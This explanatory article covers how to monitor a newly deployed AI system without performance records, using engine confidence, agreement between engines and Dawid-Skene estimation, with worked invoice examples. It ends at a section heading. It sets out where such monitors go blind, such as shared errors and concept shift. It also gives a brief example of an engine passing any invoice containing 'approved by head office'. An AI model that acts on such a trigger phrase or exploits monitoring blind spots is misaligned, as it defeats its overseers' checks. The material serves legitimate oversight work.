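# Monitoring an AI system without past performance data: engine confidence, conflicts and agreement between engines

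## What is missing when a system has no record of its past performance

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts any measurement of an AI system in at least partial operation as monitoring, whether or not it is continuous. Tests before release cannot replace monitoring, because the same input may yield different outputs on different runs and real use brings inputs that no tester thought of. An AI system can also stay online and return well-formed answers while fewer of them are right. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, calls such cases silent failures and points out that the usual software checks on speed, uptime and error messages can miss them.

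Most monitoring methods compare a system's present with its past, so they need longitudinal data, meaning records of the same system's inputs, outputs and results over time. A developer who has just launched a system has no such records but still has to decide whether to let it run.

A company might use three engines to check its incoming invoices. An engine is any component that produces its own answer or verdict, such as a language model, a classifier, a rule checker or a reasoning module. Each engine marks each invoice "valid" or "faulty". From the first day, the company can measure how confident each engine is, where the engines conflict and how consistently they agree. People disagree about whether these measurements can replace the missing records of past performance.

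### What ordinary monitoring relies on

Ordinary monitoring depends above all on labels. A label is the correct answer for a case, established independently of the engines. For an invoice, it might be what an accountant concludes after checking the order and the delivery note. Without labels, nobody can measure accuracy, count false alarms, or check whether answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times out of ten.

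Monitoring also needs a baseline, the values of a signal that count as normal for the system. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, described the standard procedure, which is to estimate how a quantity varies during normal operation and then flag values outside that range. They considered this fairly easy once somebody has chosen the quantity, but every anomaly detector needs some specification of what counts as abnormal. Suppose the three engines disagree on 18% of invoices this week. That is alarming if the rate has been 5% for the past six months, but slightly below normal if it has been 20%. Without any history, an operator can't tell whether 18% is abnormal.

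A system with no record of its performance also lacks examples of known failures, a gap that is easier to overlook. With such examples, a developer can write a rule against each failure, train a classifier to find similar ones, and replay them to see how many the monitor misses. Without them, the miss rate is unknown, so a week without alarms could mean that nothing went wrong or that the monitor missed the failures. Naveed and colleagues still list detecting previously unseen behaviour among the field's open problems.

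A system that stays the same builds up a baseline of sorts as it runs, though it may have been wrong from the start. However long it runs, it gains no labels (known correct answers) unless someone checks its verdicts, so the lack of labels matters most in what follows.

### Why the records are missing

A system often has no record of its past performance because it is new. Operating data from its predecessor may exist, but Naveed and colleagues advise against using old data to set even provisional thresholds until someone has checked that the data still fit the current model, data pipeline, operating conditions and season.

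In many fields, the outcome of a decision becomes known late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait between a decision and its label the blind period. For card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make. For insurance claims it lasts months to years, and for clinical predictions it can last years. Banks lengthen the wait by running quality checks before any software change, so six months or more can pass between detecting a possible problem and confirming it.

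The company's own reaction can prevent some labels from ever arriving. If it sends back every invoice that the engines mark "faulty", the supplier may issue a new one, and nobody finds out whether the original was correct. The remaining labels come mostly from invoices the company accepted, which is a skewed sample. Of the 94 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues, 15 report missing labels as a problem and eight propose ways to address it.

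Privacy rules are one reason records are missing. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. The company may be unable to use an outside monitoring service for the same reason. Anyone who deletes data to protect privacy also has to guess which questions will come up later. Shen and colleagues, for example, ask what a developer should log today so that an auditor can later check fairness for a group that nobody had thought to track.

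The least visible reason is that the provider can change the model. Many companies rent a language model through an API, an interface that passes requests to a model on the provider's servers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers update a model's weights, its safety policies and the infrastructure around it while customers keep sending requests to the same address. One of its examples is Anthropic's report on three bugs that had affected the performance of its model Claude Sonnet 4.

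The best count of such changes comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). The researchers queried 189 endpoints (model addresses) of ten providers every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities returned with a single token, a fragment of text. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, about 15% of the total. Of these changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public, where a customer might have expected more stability. Suspected changes can be hard to confirm. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier cases, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

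A developer with a year of logs can be in nearly the same position as a developer with none, and may not know it, because the system may have changed since the logs were recorded. This can happen even if no one has swapped the model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes substitution, where a provider serves model B under the name of model A, from drift within one name, where the provider considers the model unchanged but its configuration differs from the one that was evaluated.

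### What a developer can measure instead

A proxy signal is a quantity that a developer can measure without labels and uses in place of accuracy. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), another literature review, finds that practitioners who lack labels use measures of a model's uncertainty and comparisons with auxiliary models, among other techniques. The proxy signals discussed here are of these two kinds.

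Engine confidence is a number expressing how sure an engine is of one answer. A developer can read it from the engine's probabilities, ask the engine to state it in words, or run the engine several times on the same case and take the share of runs that give the most common answer, which is called self-consistency. Confidence is useful to the extent that it is calibrated, so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

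Cross-engine consistency is how far different engines agree on the same cases. Its basic measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases on which two engines give the same answer. The engines must be answering the same question, which is less common than one might expect. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) describes deployments made up of routers, rankers, generators and validators. A router's choice of model cannot be checked for agreement with the text that model writes.

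The conflict pattern comes from the same verdicts but also records which engines disagree with each other, on what kinds of case and with what confidence. Two systems can have the same 90% agreement rate even if one's conflicts are scattered at random and the other's all involve invoices from a single supplier.

Each signal fails to detect a type of mistake. A confident error is a wrong answer given with high confidence. Language models are prone to these errors because they can produce fluent text that is false. A shared error occurs when several engines give the same wrong answer, so no conflict appears.

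The world around the system can also change. A distribution shift is a change in the cases a system receives, compared with those it was built or tested on. For example, the company opens a branch in Poland and starts to receive Polish invoices. A concept shift is a change in which answer is correct for the same input. For example, if the government raises the sales tax on 1 January, the same invoice can be valid in December and faulty in January.

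Solozobov tested how well proxy signals catch each of these. He took a public set of about 590,000 card transactions, injected shifts and withheld the labels for simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free indicators caught every distribution shift, including those mixed with other changes, but missed concept shift whenever the inputs kept their old distribution. The first result calls for some caution, since it rests on one dataset and on shifts that Solozobov designed himself. The second is more reliable, because if the engines are the same and the stream of invoices looks the same, the verdicts, confidence values and conflicts will look the same too, however many verdicts have become wrong. Monitoring for concept shift is still rare in practice, and only two of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed include it.

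Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody specified or tested for and that appears only in operation. For example, an engine might start to pass any invoice whose notes field contains the phrase "approved by head office". Nobody could have trained a detector for this, because there is no example of it on file.

### Is it right, how accurate is it, has it changed

When people say that a signal "works", they may mean that it answers any one of three questions, and a signal can be good for one and useless for the others.

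*Is this answer right?* The company asks this about a single invoice to decide whether to send it to a person. A signal can help even if all its values are too high. If wrong verdicts tend to have lower confidence than right ones, the company can check the lowest-scoring invoices first without knowing how many errors there are overall.

The system's current accuracy is an average that helps a manager decide whether to keep the system running. An accuracy of 94% does not show which 6% of verdicts are wrong, but it may be all the manager needs.

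*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames the question of whether a model has changed as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the model's parameters are the same as at the start, and the alternative is that they differ, whether through further training, compression or some other modification. Such a test needs no labels, only outputs saved from an earlier date. But detecting a change does not show whether the system got better or worse, and finding no change does not show that the system is right, since it may have been wrong since launch.

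A detected change does not by itself show a loss of accuracy, though much of the practice treats it as if it did. Naveed and colleagues conclude that existing approaches are better at finding visible changes than at showing whether the changes do any harm. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, an algorithm that uses disagreement and is meant to raise an alarm only when a shift damages accuracy. Its guarantees depend on certain assumptions, and the share of harmful shifts it caught was noisy from one run to the next.

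### One record, two possible truths

In the first week, engines A, B and C check 1,000 unlabeled invoices. All three agree on 820. A alone differs from the other two on 60, B alone on 80 and C alone on 40. Because there are only two possible verdicts, at least two engines always agree, so these counts cover all 1,000 invoices. A and B give the same verdict on 860 invoices (the 820 plus the 40 on which C alone differs), or 86%, while A and C agree on 90% and B and C on 88%. A's mean confidence is 0.94.

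Suppose the lone engine is wrong in every conflict and every unanimous verdict is right. A is then wrong on 60 invoices, B on 80 and C on 40. If 100 of the unanimous verdicts are also wrong, each engine makes 100 more errors.

| | Engine A | Engine B | Engine C | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices on which the engine stands alone | 60 | 80 | 40 | n/a |
| Error rate with no shared errors | 6% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
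| Error rate with 100 shared errors | 16% | 18% | 14% | 10% |

Everything the company has measured, including A's mean confidence, is the same in both cases. In the first case, the company can pay every invoice the majority approves without making a mistake, but in the second, the majority is wrong on one invoice in ten. The second case could arise just because the tax rate went up on the Monday and all three engines still apply the old one.

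A's confidence makes the case with no shared errors look more likely than it is. In that case A is right 94% of the time, which matches its mean confidence of 0.94. With 100 shared errors, A is right 84% of the time and its confidence is ten points too high. The 94% figure assumes that there are no shared errors, so the match can't confirm that assumption, though a developer could easily think it does.

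The ranking of the engines is the same in both cases, with C making the fewest errors and B the most. But even this ranking depends on the assumption that the lone engine is always wrong, which may be false. If C were the only engine with the new tax rate, some of its 40 lone verdicts could be correct.

The test of a proxy signal for accuracy is whether its value would differ between no shared errors and 100. The bare counts and the mean confidence fail this test. A more detailed record might do better, such as the confidence for each invoice or the types of invoice on which the engines conflict. An added assumption about how engines make mistakes might also help. On one view, though, nothing is enough without at least a few invoices that a person has checked.

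## The view that an engine's own confidence is the first signal to watch

Engine A's mean confidence was 0.94 whether or not the three engines shared 100 errors. People who would still watch confidence first can reply that the mean leaves out most of the information. A developer gets a separate confidence value for every invoice from the first day and can immediately send the least certain invoices to an accountant. Measuring agreement or conflict requires at least two engines that answer the same question, and many companies run only one. Confidence can be measured with a single engine, often without extra computation, because the engine already computes probabilities to produce its answer.

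Confidence is also useful when the engines don't conflict. All three engines gave the same verdict on 820 of the 1,000 invoices. If the accountant has time to check 50 of those 820, A's confidence can help choose which ones, since the verdicts alone give no reason to pick one invoice over another.

Confidence values don't have to be calibrated for this use, as long as right answers tend to get higher values than wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence values give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If an engine is right on 94% of invoices and reports 0.94 for every one, it is perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.5.

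Someone also has to act on the reported confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can score well on calibration and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does.

### Four ways to obtain the number

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum over all tokens. Suppose engine A can answer only "valid" or "faulty", with raw scores of 3.0 and 0.25. Then *e*^3.0 is about 20.1 and *e*^0.25 is about 1.3, so "valid" gets 20.1 / 21.4, or 0.94. A classifier computes probabilities for its categories in the same way. Some researchers use the entropy of the probabilities instead of the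 highest probability. Entropy is low when one option has nearly all the probability and high when several options share it.

Longer answers are harder to score. The probabilities of ten tokens at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, although no single token was doubtful. A developer can restrict the calculation to the tokens that matter, such as the amount on an invoice. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) compared both options on models that pick out names in financial text. On the kind of text the models were trained on, the probability of the whole output was the best error detector, with an AUROC of 0.839. On news and tweets, its AUROC fell to 0.661 and 0.626, while confidence in the extracted names alone reached 0.690 and 0.721. A developer who chose between the two measures by testing them on familiar text before launch would have picked the worse one for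 news and tweets.

The developer can ask the engine to rate its confidence from 0% to 100%. This works with any language model that returns text, but the ratings vary a lot in quality. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Larger models can do better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 frontier models, and two of them scored better on stated confidence than the human tester. Several others scored worse than a calibrated random guesser, despite reasonable accuracy. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones, so a developer has to test the percentages from the particular model in use.

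The evidence on whether to ask for a percentage or read the token probabilities looks contradictory. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* cites 2023 work in which the stated percentage beat token probabilities for instruction-tuned models, whereas *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* finds that the entropy of the probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better. Both may be true, because the evidence favors stated percentages mostly for calibration and entropy for ranking.

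*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, introduced a two-step way to measure a model's confidence. The model first answers a question, then receives the question and its answer and has to say whether the answer is true. Its confidence, written P(True), is the probability it gives to the token "True". Because this is the probability of a single token, it doesn't automatically shrink as answers get longer, as it would if the probabilities of all the answer's tokens were multiplied. The larger models in the study were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format, and P(True) improved when the model saw several of its own sampled answers before judging one. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. These predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task, and the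 training requires questions with known answers, so this variant is of little use to a developer without labels.

**Self-consistency.** The developer runs the engine K times on the same invoice, with random sampling on. If K is 5 and four runs return "valid", the confidence is 0.8. With five runs and two possible verdicts, the confidence can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, so many invoices will tie. When the answers are free text, two runs may give the same answer in different words. The semantic entropy method groups the answers by meaning, then measures how widely they spread over the groups.

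On financial text, self-consistency, measured as the vote share across repeated runs, was far better calibrated than token probabilities. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* reports an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.10 to 0.12 for the vote share and 0.36 to 0.41 for the token probabilities of the extracted names. However, among answers with the highest vote share, the relation between confidence and accuracy reversed on news and tweets, because the model could give the same wrong answer on every run.

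| Method | Access the developer needs | Cost beyond the answer itself |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The engine's raw scores, or an API that returns log-probabilities | None |
| Stated percentage | Text only | A few more tokens or one short request |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short request |
| Self-consistency | Text only, with random sampling | K − 1 more full answers |

None of these rows applies to a rule checker. It produces no probabilities or confidence percentages, and it returns the same verdict on every run, so its self-consistency is always 1.0. The claim that every answer has a confidence value therefore holds for language models and most classifiers, but not for every engine.

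### From confidence to an estimate of accuracy

There are three common ways to turn the confidence values for single cases into an estimate of the system's accuracy.

Average confidence is the mean of the engine's top probability over all new cases. If the engine is calibrated on those cases, the mean equals its accuracy.

Difference of confidences starts from a set of earlier cases with known answers. It takes the accuracy on that set and subtracts the fall in mean confidence since then:

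estimated accuracy = earlier accuracy − (earlier mean confidence − new mean confidence)

Average thresholded confidence also uses the earlier set. The developer chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of earlier cases above it equals the engine's accuracy on those cases. The engine's estimated accuracy on new cases is the share of them above the same threshold.

Suppose an accountant has checked ten invoices and found that engine A was right on eight. Ten new invoices then arrive that nobody has checked.

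| | Engine A's confidence | Mean | Values above 0.88 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked invoices | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.74 | 0.92 | 8 | 8 |
| New invoices | 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.89, 0.86, 0.80, 0.72, 0.69 | 0.87 | 6 | unknown |

Average confidence gives an estimate of 87%. Difference of confidences gives 80 − (92 − 87), or 75%. For average thresholded confidence, a threshold of 0.88 works because eight of the ten checked invoices score above it. Six of the new invoices also do, so the estimate is 60%. The two checked invoices below the threshold need not be the two that A got wrong, since the method only matches the counts.

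Only average confidence works without a labelled reference set, so a company that has never checked a verdict can calculate the 87% but neither of the other two figures. Average confidence is also the estimate most exposed to overconfidence. On the checked invoices, A's mean confidence was 12 points above its accuracy, and the company could not have learned that from the new values alone. Difference of confidences corrects for the 12 points, but it assumes that A is equally overconfident on the new invoices. Average thresholded confidence assumes that the share of values below 0.88 still matches the share of errors.

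A developer without checked cases could borrow a reference set from a public benchmark. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) does something similar for language models. It records how the entropy of the token probabilities changes during an answer, and trains a small classifier on a few labelled benchmarks to predict from this record whether the answer is right. It then averages the predictions to estimate accuracy on other benchmarks. One version was trained on a set of school mathematics problems and a set of olympiad problems. The researchers first tested the estimates on science and mathematics questions with checkable answers. A developer who applied a classifier trained on such questions to invoices would be assuming that entropy and error are linked in the same way there.

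### How close the estimates came on image classifiers

The main tests of these three estimates date from 2021 and 2022 and mostly used image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of categories. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tested ten ways to predict the accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They predicted accuracy on six sets of images from other sources, including video frames, sketches and artworks, and averaged the results over 12 network designs.

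Assuming that accuracy had stayed the same gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Using average confidence as the estimate reduced the error to 9.2 points, and subtracting the fall in confidence from the earlier accuracy, a method called difference of confidences, reduced it to 7.2. The researchers reduced it further, to 5.0 points, by fitting a regression that converts a fall in confidence into a fall in accuracy, using artificially blurred and distorted images with known labels. None of the established measures they tested of how far the new images differ statistically from the old ones beat average confidence. This is probably the best historical evidence for the view that confidence should come first, because the simplest estimate, which needs no labels, did better than methods that used more data.

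The errors behind these averages varied widely between sets. Average confidence came within five points on the video frames and on one set collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure, but it did much worse on sketches and artworks. On ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs that researchers selected because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong, it was off by 47.6 points, and even difference of confidences with the regression was off by 38.9.

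*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence and compared it with difference of confidences and average confidence on a wider range of data, including satellite images and product reviews. The best version of the new method puts the threshold on entropy instead of the top probability. On natural variations of ImageNet, it was off by 0.8 points, compared with 5.8 for difference of confidences and 6.0 for average confidence.

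These three figures come from classifiers corrected with temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by one number so that confidence matches accuracy on a labelled set. Without that correction, the error of average confidence on the same images was 18.1 points. On the satellite images it was 33.5 points without the correction and 12.8 with it. A developer without labels can't do the scaling, so the larger errors are the relevant ones.

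All methods got much worse when familiar categories contained unfamiliar members. Garg and colleagues tested this with datasets in which a category, such as an animal group, contained different subgroups in training and in use. Average confidence was off by 26 points on one dataset and 30 on another, while average thresholded confidence was off by 11 and 18. The invoice company's Polish branch might be a comparable case, since its documents are still invoices but of a kind the engines may never have seen.

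Garg and colleagues also worked out when their method succeeds in a simple artificial problem with one reliable feature and one misleading feature. The threshold stays correct if the misleading feature becomes more or less common among the new cases. If the reliable feature's range narrows, the method overestimates accuracy. They also proved that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift. The case for checking at least some answers by hand relies on this result.

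### How the answers spread over the categories

The measures so far use one number per case and ignore which category the engine chose. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023) argued in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* that the chosen categories are a second clue. When images change, a network's internal representations of them often collapse into a few clusters. The network then assigns most images to a few categories, and may do so with high confidence. Dispersity, the degree to which the predictions spread evenly over all categories, drops when this happens.

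To combine dispersity with confidence, the researchers wrote the predictions as a matrix P, with one row for each of n cases and one column for each of k categories, and computed its nuclear norm. This is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its independent directions. Dividing by √(min(n, k) × n) makes 1 the highest possible score. Take four invoices and two verdicts:

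- If the engine is completely sure that all four are valid, the singular values are 2 and 0, and the score is 2 / √8, or 0.71.
- If it is completely sure that two are valid and two are faulty, both singular values are √2, and the score is 1.
- If it gives both verdicts a probability of 0.5 on every invoice, the score is 0.5.

Average confidence would be 1 in both of the first two cases, so only the nuclear norm tells them apart.

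*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 12 measures, with newer networks and more kinds of image distortion. It reported R², the share of the variation in accuracy between test sets that a straight line fitted to the scores explains. The nuclear norm averaged 0.984, compared with 0.891 for average thresholded confidence, 0.865 for difference of confidences and 0.863 for average confidence. The nuclear norm's advantage came mostly from networks on which confidence did badly. For one network that identifies bird species, average confidence reached 0.533 and the nuclear norm 0.987. Even with a high R², converting a score into an accuracy percentage requires first fitting the line on test sets with labels.

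Ranking several engines by accuracy needs no such line. The 2025 study also tested this, on hundreds of models, by measuring the rank correlation between each score and true accuracy, where 1 means both give the same order. The nuclear norm averaged 0.883, average thresholded confidence 0.760 and average confidence 0.656. On the hardest test, in which the models had to decide whether tissue on medical slides contained a tumour, the nuclear norm reached 0.772 and average confidence only 0.192. A company that picked the engine with the highest average confidence could easily choose one of the weaker ones.

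Dispersity is highest when predictions are spread evenly across categories, which is a problem for the invoice company. Suppose that 95 of 100 invoices are valid. An engine that classifies them all correctly with complete confidence scores 0.85. An engine that marks half of them faulty with complete confidence scores 1, although at least 45 of its verdicts are wrong. Deng and colleagues found that the nuclear norm became less reliable once the rarest category had less than 0.4 times as many cases as the most common one, and the ratio for these invoices is about 0.05. Average confidence and difference of confidences stayed reliable at every level of imbalance they tested. The researchers suggest comparing the predictions with the true mix of categories instead of an even one, which would help a company that knows roughly what share of its invoices is faulty.

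### When the engine hides its probabilities

Many of these methods depend on token probabilities, which the providers of the strongest models often don't supply. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) looked for a substitute for these probabilities to use with agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools, for instance to issue a refund or query a database. Their baselines were self-consistency and the stated percentage, the two methods that need only text.

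The AUROC of self-consistency depended heavily on the agent. The researchers sampled each agent five times per task. Two agents from a widely used closed model family repeated the identical tool call 94% to 96% of the time, and their AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.62. For a family with more varied answers, it was 0.76 to 0.81. Counting identical repeats requires no labels, so a developer can find out in advance which case applies.

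The substitute is a smaller open-weight model, usually Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, that runs beside the agent. It reads the same request, the description of the available tools and the action the agent proposes, and its own log-probabilities become the confidence score. If the agent wants to pay 1,250 euros for an invoice, the researchers can extract the score in four ways:

- For the *verdict*, the open model has to say whether the action is correct, and the score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". This is P(True) with a different model as the judge.
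- *Teacher forcing* feeds the agent's action through the open model and records how probable that model finds each value in it, such as "1,250".
- *Request-PMI* (pointwise mutual information) subtracts the log-probability of the same value when the open model can't see the request. If "1,250" has a probability of 0.6 with the request and 0.02 without it, the difference is log 30, or about 3.4. A default value such as "EUR", with a probability of 0.9 either way, gets 0.
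- *Tool-choice competition* measures whether the open model prefers the agent's tool to similar ones.

The tests covered tool calls, shell commands, programs and database queries by five agents from three model families. Zhao and colleagues used only benchmarks whose results a program can check, so no language model judged correctness. The verdict was best at catching actions that were wrong as a whole, while the likelihood-based scores were better at catching wrong values.

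One experiment compared two ways of obtaining confidence from the same Qwen3 model on the same material. Using the probability of "yes" instead of a stated number between 0 and 100 raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets. The model's ability can't explain the difference, since the model was the same, so some information seems to be lost when a model states its confidence as a number.

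The gains over the agents' own stated confidence were uneven. Over 2,439 cases from five datasets, the open model's verdict beat stated confidence by just 0.022 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.043). The most striking result was an AUROC of 0.825 against 0.598 on hard programming tasks, but it covers only 139 programs and used a large open model as the scorer, so it does not show that a small one would be enough. Stated confidence did practically as well on database queries. Request-PMI beat stated confidence by 0.07 to 0.28 on a set of single tool calls by the three agents outside the closed family. The comparison with self-consistency was clearer for the two repetitive agents, where the likelihood-based scores reached 0.72 to 0.77.

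A developer could use the score to decide which actions run automatically. When the researchers accepted only the highest-scoring half of the calls, accuracy among them rose from 69% to 74% on one benchmark and from 37% to 52% on another. When they showed the agent the score after each step, success rose from 40% to 52% on shell tasks and from 60% to 73% on a set of app-based tasks. But showing random numbers instead also raised the app-based result to 73%, so the content of the score made no difference there. Random numbers had no clear effect on the shell tasks. The researchers attribute this difference to the feedback the agent gets. Mistakes in the app-based tasks usually trigger an error message, which the agent can read for itself, whereas a wrong shell command often returns a plausible result.

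Running the open model took about 0.12 to 0.16 seconds per call on a single graphics processor. But using it weakens the original argument for confidence, that one engine is enough, because the score measures how improbable an answer is under a second model. Some people treat that as a measure of agreement.

The method also has two limits that matter for a system without records. First, Zhao and colleagues do not claim that it works for actions whose correctness depends on a fact missing from the material. If the sales tax has changed and neither the invoice nor the request mentions it, the open model cannot detect the change. Second, a high likelihood sometimes points to the wrong action, because a common default value looks more probable than an unusual but correct one. The developer then has to reverse the score, and needs labelled cases from the same kind of task to find out when to do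 so. The verdict looks safer for a developer who has no such cases, but its AUROC was only 0.517, barely above chance, on tasks that lacked a piece of information the tool required.

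## The view that agreement between engines measures accuracy

The open model that Zhao and colleagues ran beside an agent was useful because it did not always make the same mistakes as the agent. People who would monitor agreement first rely on the same fact. Engine A can misread an invoice and still report 97% confidence in its verdict, and running it again may repeat the misreading. An engine with different training data or a different design is less likely to get that particular invoice wrong. If it returns the same verdict as A, the simplest explanation is that both are right.

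Suppose two engines are each wrong on 10% of invoices and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Both are right on 81% of invoices and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%, and a verdict they agree on is wrong one time in 82. With a third such engine, a unanimous verdict is wrong one time in 730.

The argument is stronger when there are more than two possible answers. For example, two engines that both extract the wrong amount due will usually give different amounts. If each engine is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and there are ten equally likely wrong amounts, an amount they agree on is wrong only once in 811 times. The benefit is smaller in practice because some wrong amounts, such as the total before tax, are much more likely than others.

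Agreement rates across many invoices also give information about each engine's accuracy. With three engines, a developer can work out the error rates from them without any labels.

### From three agreement rates to three error rates

Let *e*ᵢ be the error rate of engine *i*, and *e*ᵢⱼ the share of cases on which engines *i* and *j* are both wrong. When there are only two possible verdicts, two engines agree if both are right or both are wrong. The share on which both are right is 1 − *e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ, because subtracting the two error rates removes the joint errors twice. Adding the share on which both are wrong gives

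agreement = 1 − *e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ + 2*e*ᵢⱼ

This holds for any two engines. If their errors are independent, *e*ᵢⱼ equals *e*ᵢ × *e*ⱼ, and the equation becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2*e*ᵢ)(1 − 2*e*ⱼ)

The left side is the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate. Each factor on the right is one engine's margin, meaning the share of cases it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. The margin is 1 for a perfect engine and 0 for a coin toss.

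Two engines give one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough. Three engines give three equations with three unknowns. On the company's 1,000 invoices, A and B agree on 86%, A and C on 90%, and B and C on 88%, so:

- A's margin × B's margin = 0.72
- A's margin × C's margin = 0.80
- B's margin × C's margin = 0.76

Multiplying the two equations that contain A and dividing by the one that doesn't gives the square of A's margin: 0.72 × 0.80 / 0.76, or 0.758. A's margin is therefore 0.871 and its error rate is 6.5%. The same steps give error rates of 8.6% for B and 4.1% for C. With only 1,000 invoices, chance could easily shift A's estimated error rate by a percentage point or more.

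These rates are slightly higher than the 6%, 8% and 4% obtained by assuming that the lone engine is always wrong. If errors are independent, then on about 11 of the 1,000 invoices two engines should be wrong and the third right, so the majority verdict has an estimated error rate of 1.1%.

The calculation assumes that the engines are better than chance. Error rates of 93.5%, 91.4% and 95.9% would produce the same agreement rates, since two engines that are nearly always wrong also nearly always agree. Few companies would launch engines that inaccurate, so the assumption is fairly safe.

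It is much harder to accept that the engines' errors are independent. With 100 shared errors, the true error rates were 16%, 18% and 14%, but the agreement rates were the same, so the equations would still give 6.5%, 8.6% and 4.1%. The company can't check the assumption with these data either, because three equations in three unknowns usually have a solution whether or not the errors are independent. The share of unanimous verdicts adds no information. With two possible verdicts, it follows from the three pairwise rates: (0.86 + 0.90 + 0.88 − 1) / 2 = 0.82.

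### Estimating the error rates and the answers together

Statisticians were working on this problem by 1979, when Dawid and Skene published *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to estimate how often different observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true entries. Their algorithm, which they called slow but sure, alternates between two steps. One step estimates the probable true answers from the current error rates, and the other re-estimates the error rates from those answers, according to Toloka's documentation for a present-day implementation, *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*.

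A simplified version, with one error rate per engine and both verdicts equally likely beforehand, runs as follows on the invoices:

1. Take the majority verdict as the provisional truth. A is then wrong on 6% of invoices, B on 8% and C on 4%.
2. Use these rates to reconsider the conflicts. When C stands alone, either C is wrong and the others are right (0.04 × 0.94 × 0.92 = 0.0346), or C is right and the others are both wrong (0.96 × 0.06 × 0.08 = 0.0046). C is therefore right with a probability of about 12%, or on roughly five of its 40 lone verdicts. The same calculation credits A with three of its 60 and B with two of its 80.
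3. Count the errors again with these corrections. The rates become 6.4%, 8.6% and 4.1%.

Further rounds settle on 6.5%, 8.6% and 4.1%, the same figures as the equations. Unlike the equations, this method also gives the company a probability for every invoice, so it can see that a lone verdict from C deserves more attention than one from B.

Dawid and Skene's full model has separate error rates for each true answer. Invoices need these because overlooking a faulty invoice and rejecting a valid one are different mistakes. Suppose 10% of invoices are faulty, and every engine overlooks 40% of the faulty ones but never rejects a valid one. Each engine then has an error rate of 4%. Even if the engines overlook faulty invoices independently, two of them will both be wrong on 1.6% of all invoices, ten times as many as 4% × 4%. They agree on 95.2%, from which the equations give an error rate of only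 2.5%. The full model avoids this underestimate because it requires the engines' errors to be independent only among invoices with the same true verdict.

Estimating these separate rates requires more than the agreement rates. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticizes the agreement equations because an agreement rate reduces all the possible combinations of verdicts to one number. When each engine chooses between two verdicts, *n* engines can produce 2ⁿ different combinations, or eight for three engines.

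The same paper cites the square root in the solution as evidence against independence. An error rate on 1,000 invoices is a whole number of errors divided by 1,000, but A's margin is the square root of 72/95, which is not a ratio of whole numbers, so the errors on these invoices can't have been exactly independent. This argument is correct but not very informative. Even engines with independent errors would fail the test on most finite samples, because the counts vary by chance, and a failure doesn't show whether the dependence is trivial or severe.

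A related method uses covariances, which measure how strongly two engines' verdicts vary together. When engines have two possible verdicts, the covariance of any pair is a product of one factor per engine, much like the product of margins above. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses this fact, which makes the calculation fast for many engines. The method also relies on independent errors.

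### Relaxing the independence assumption

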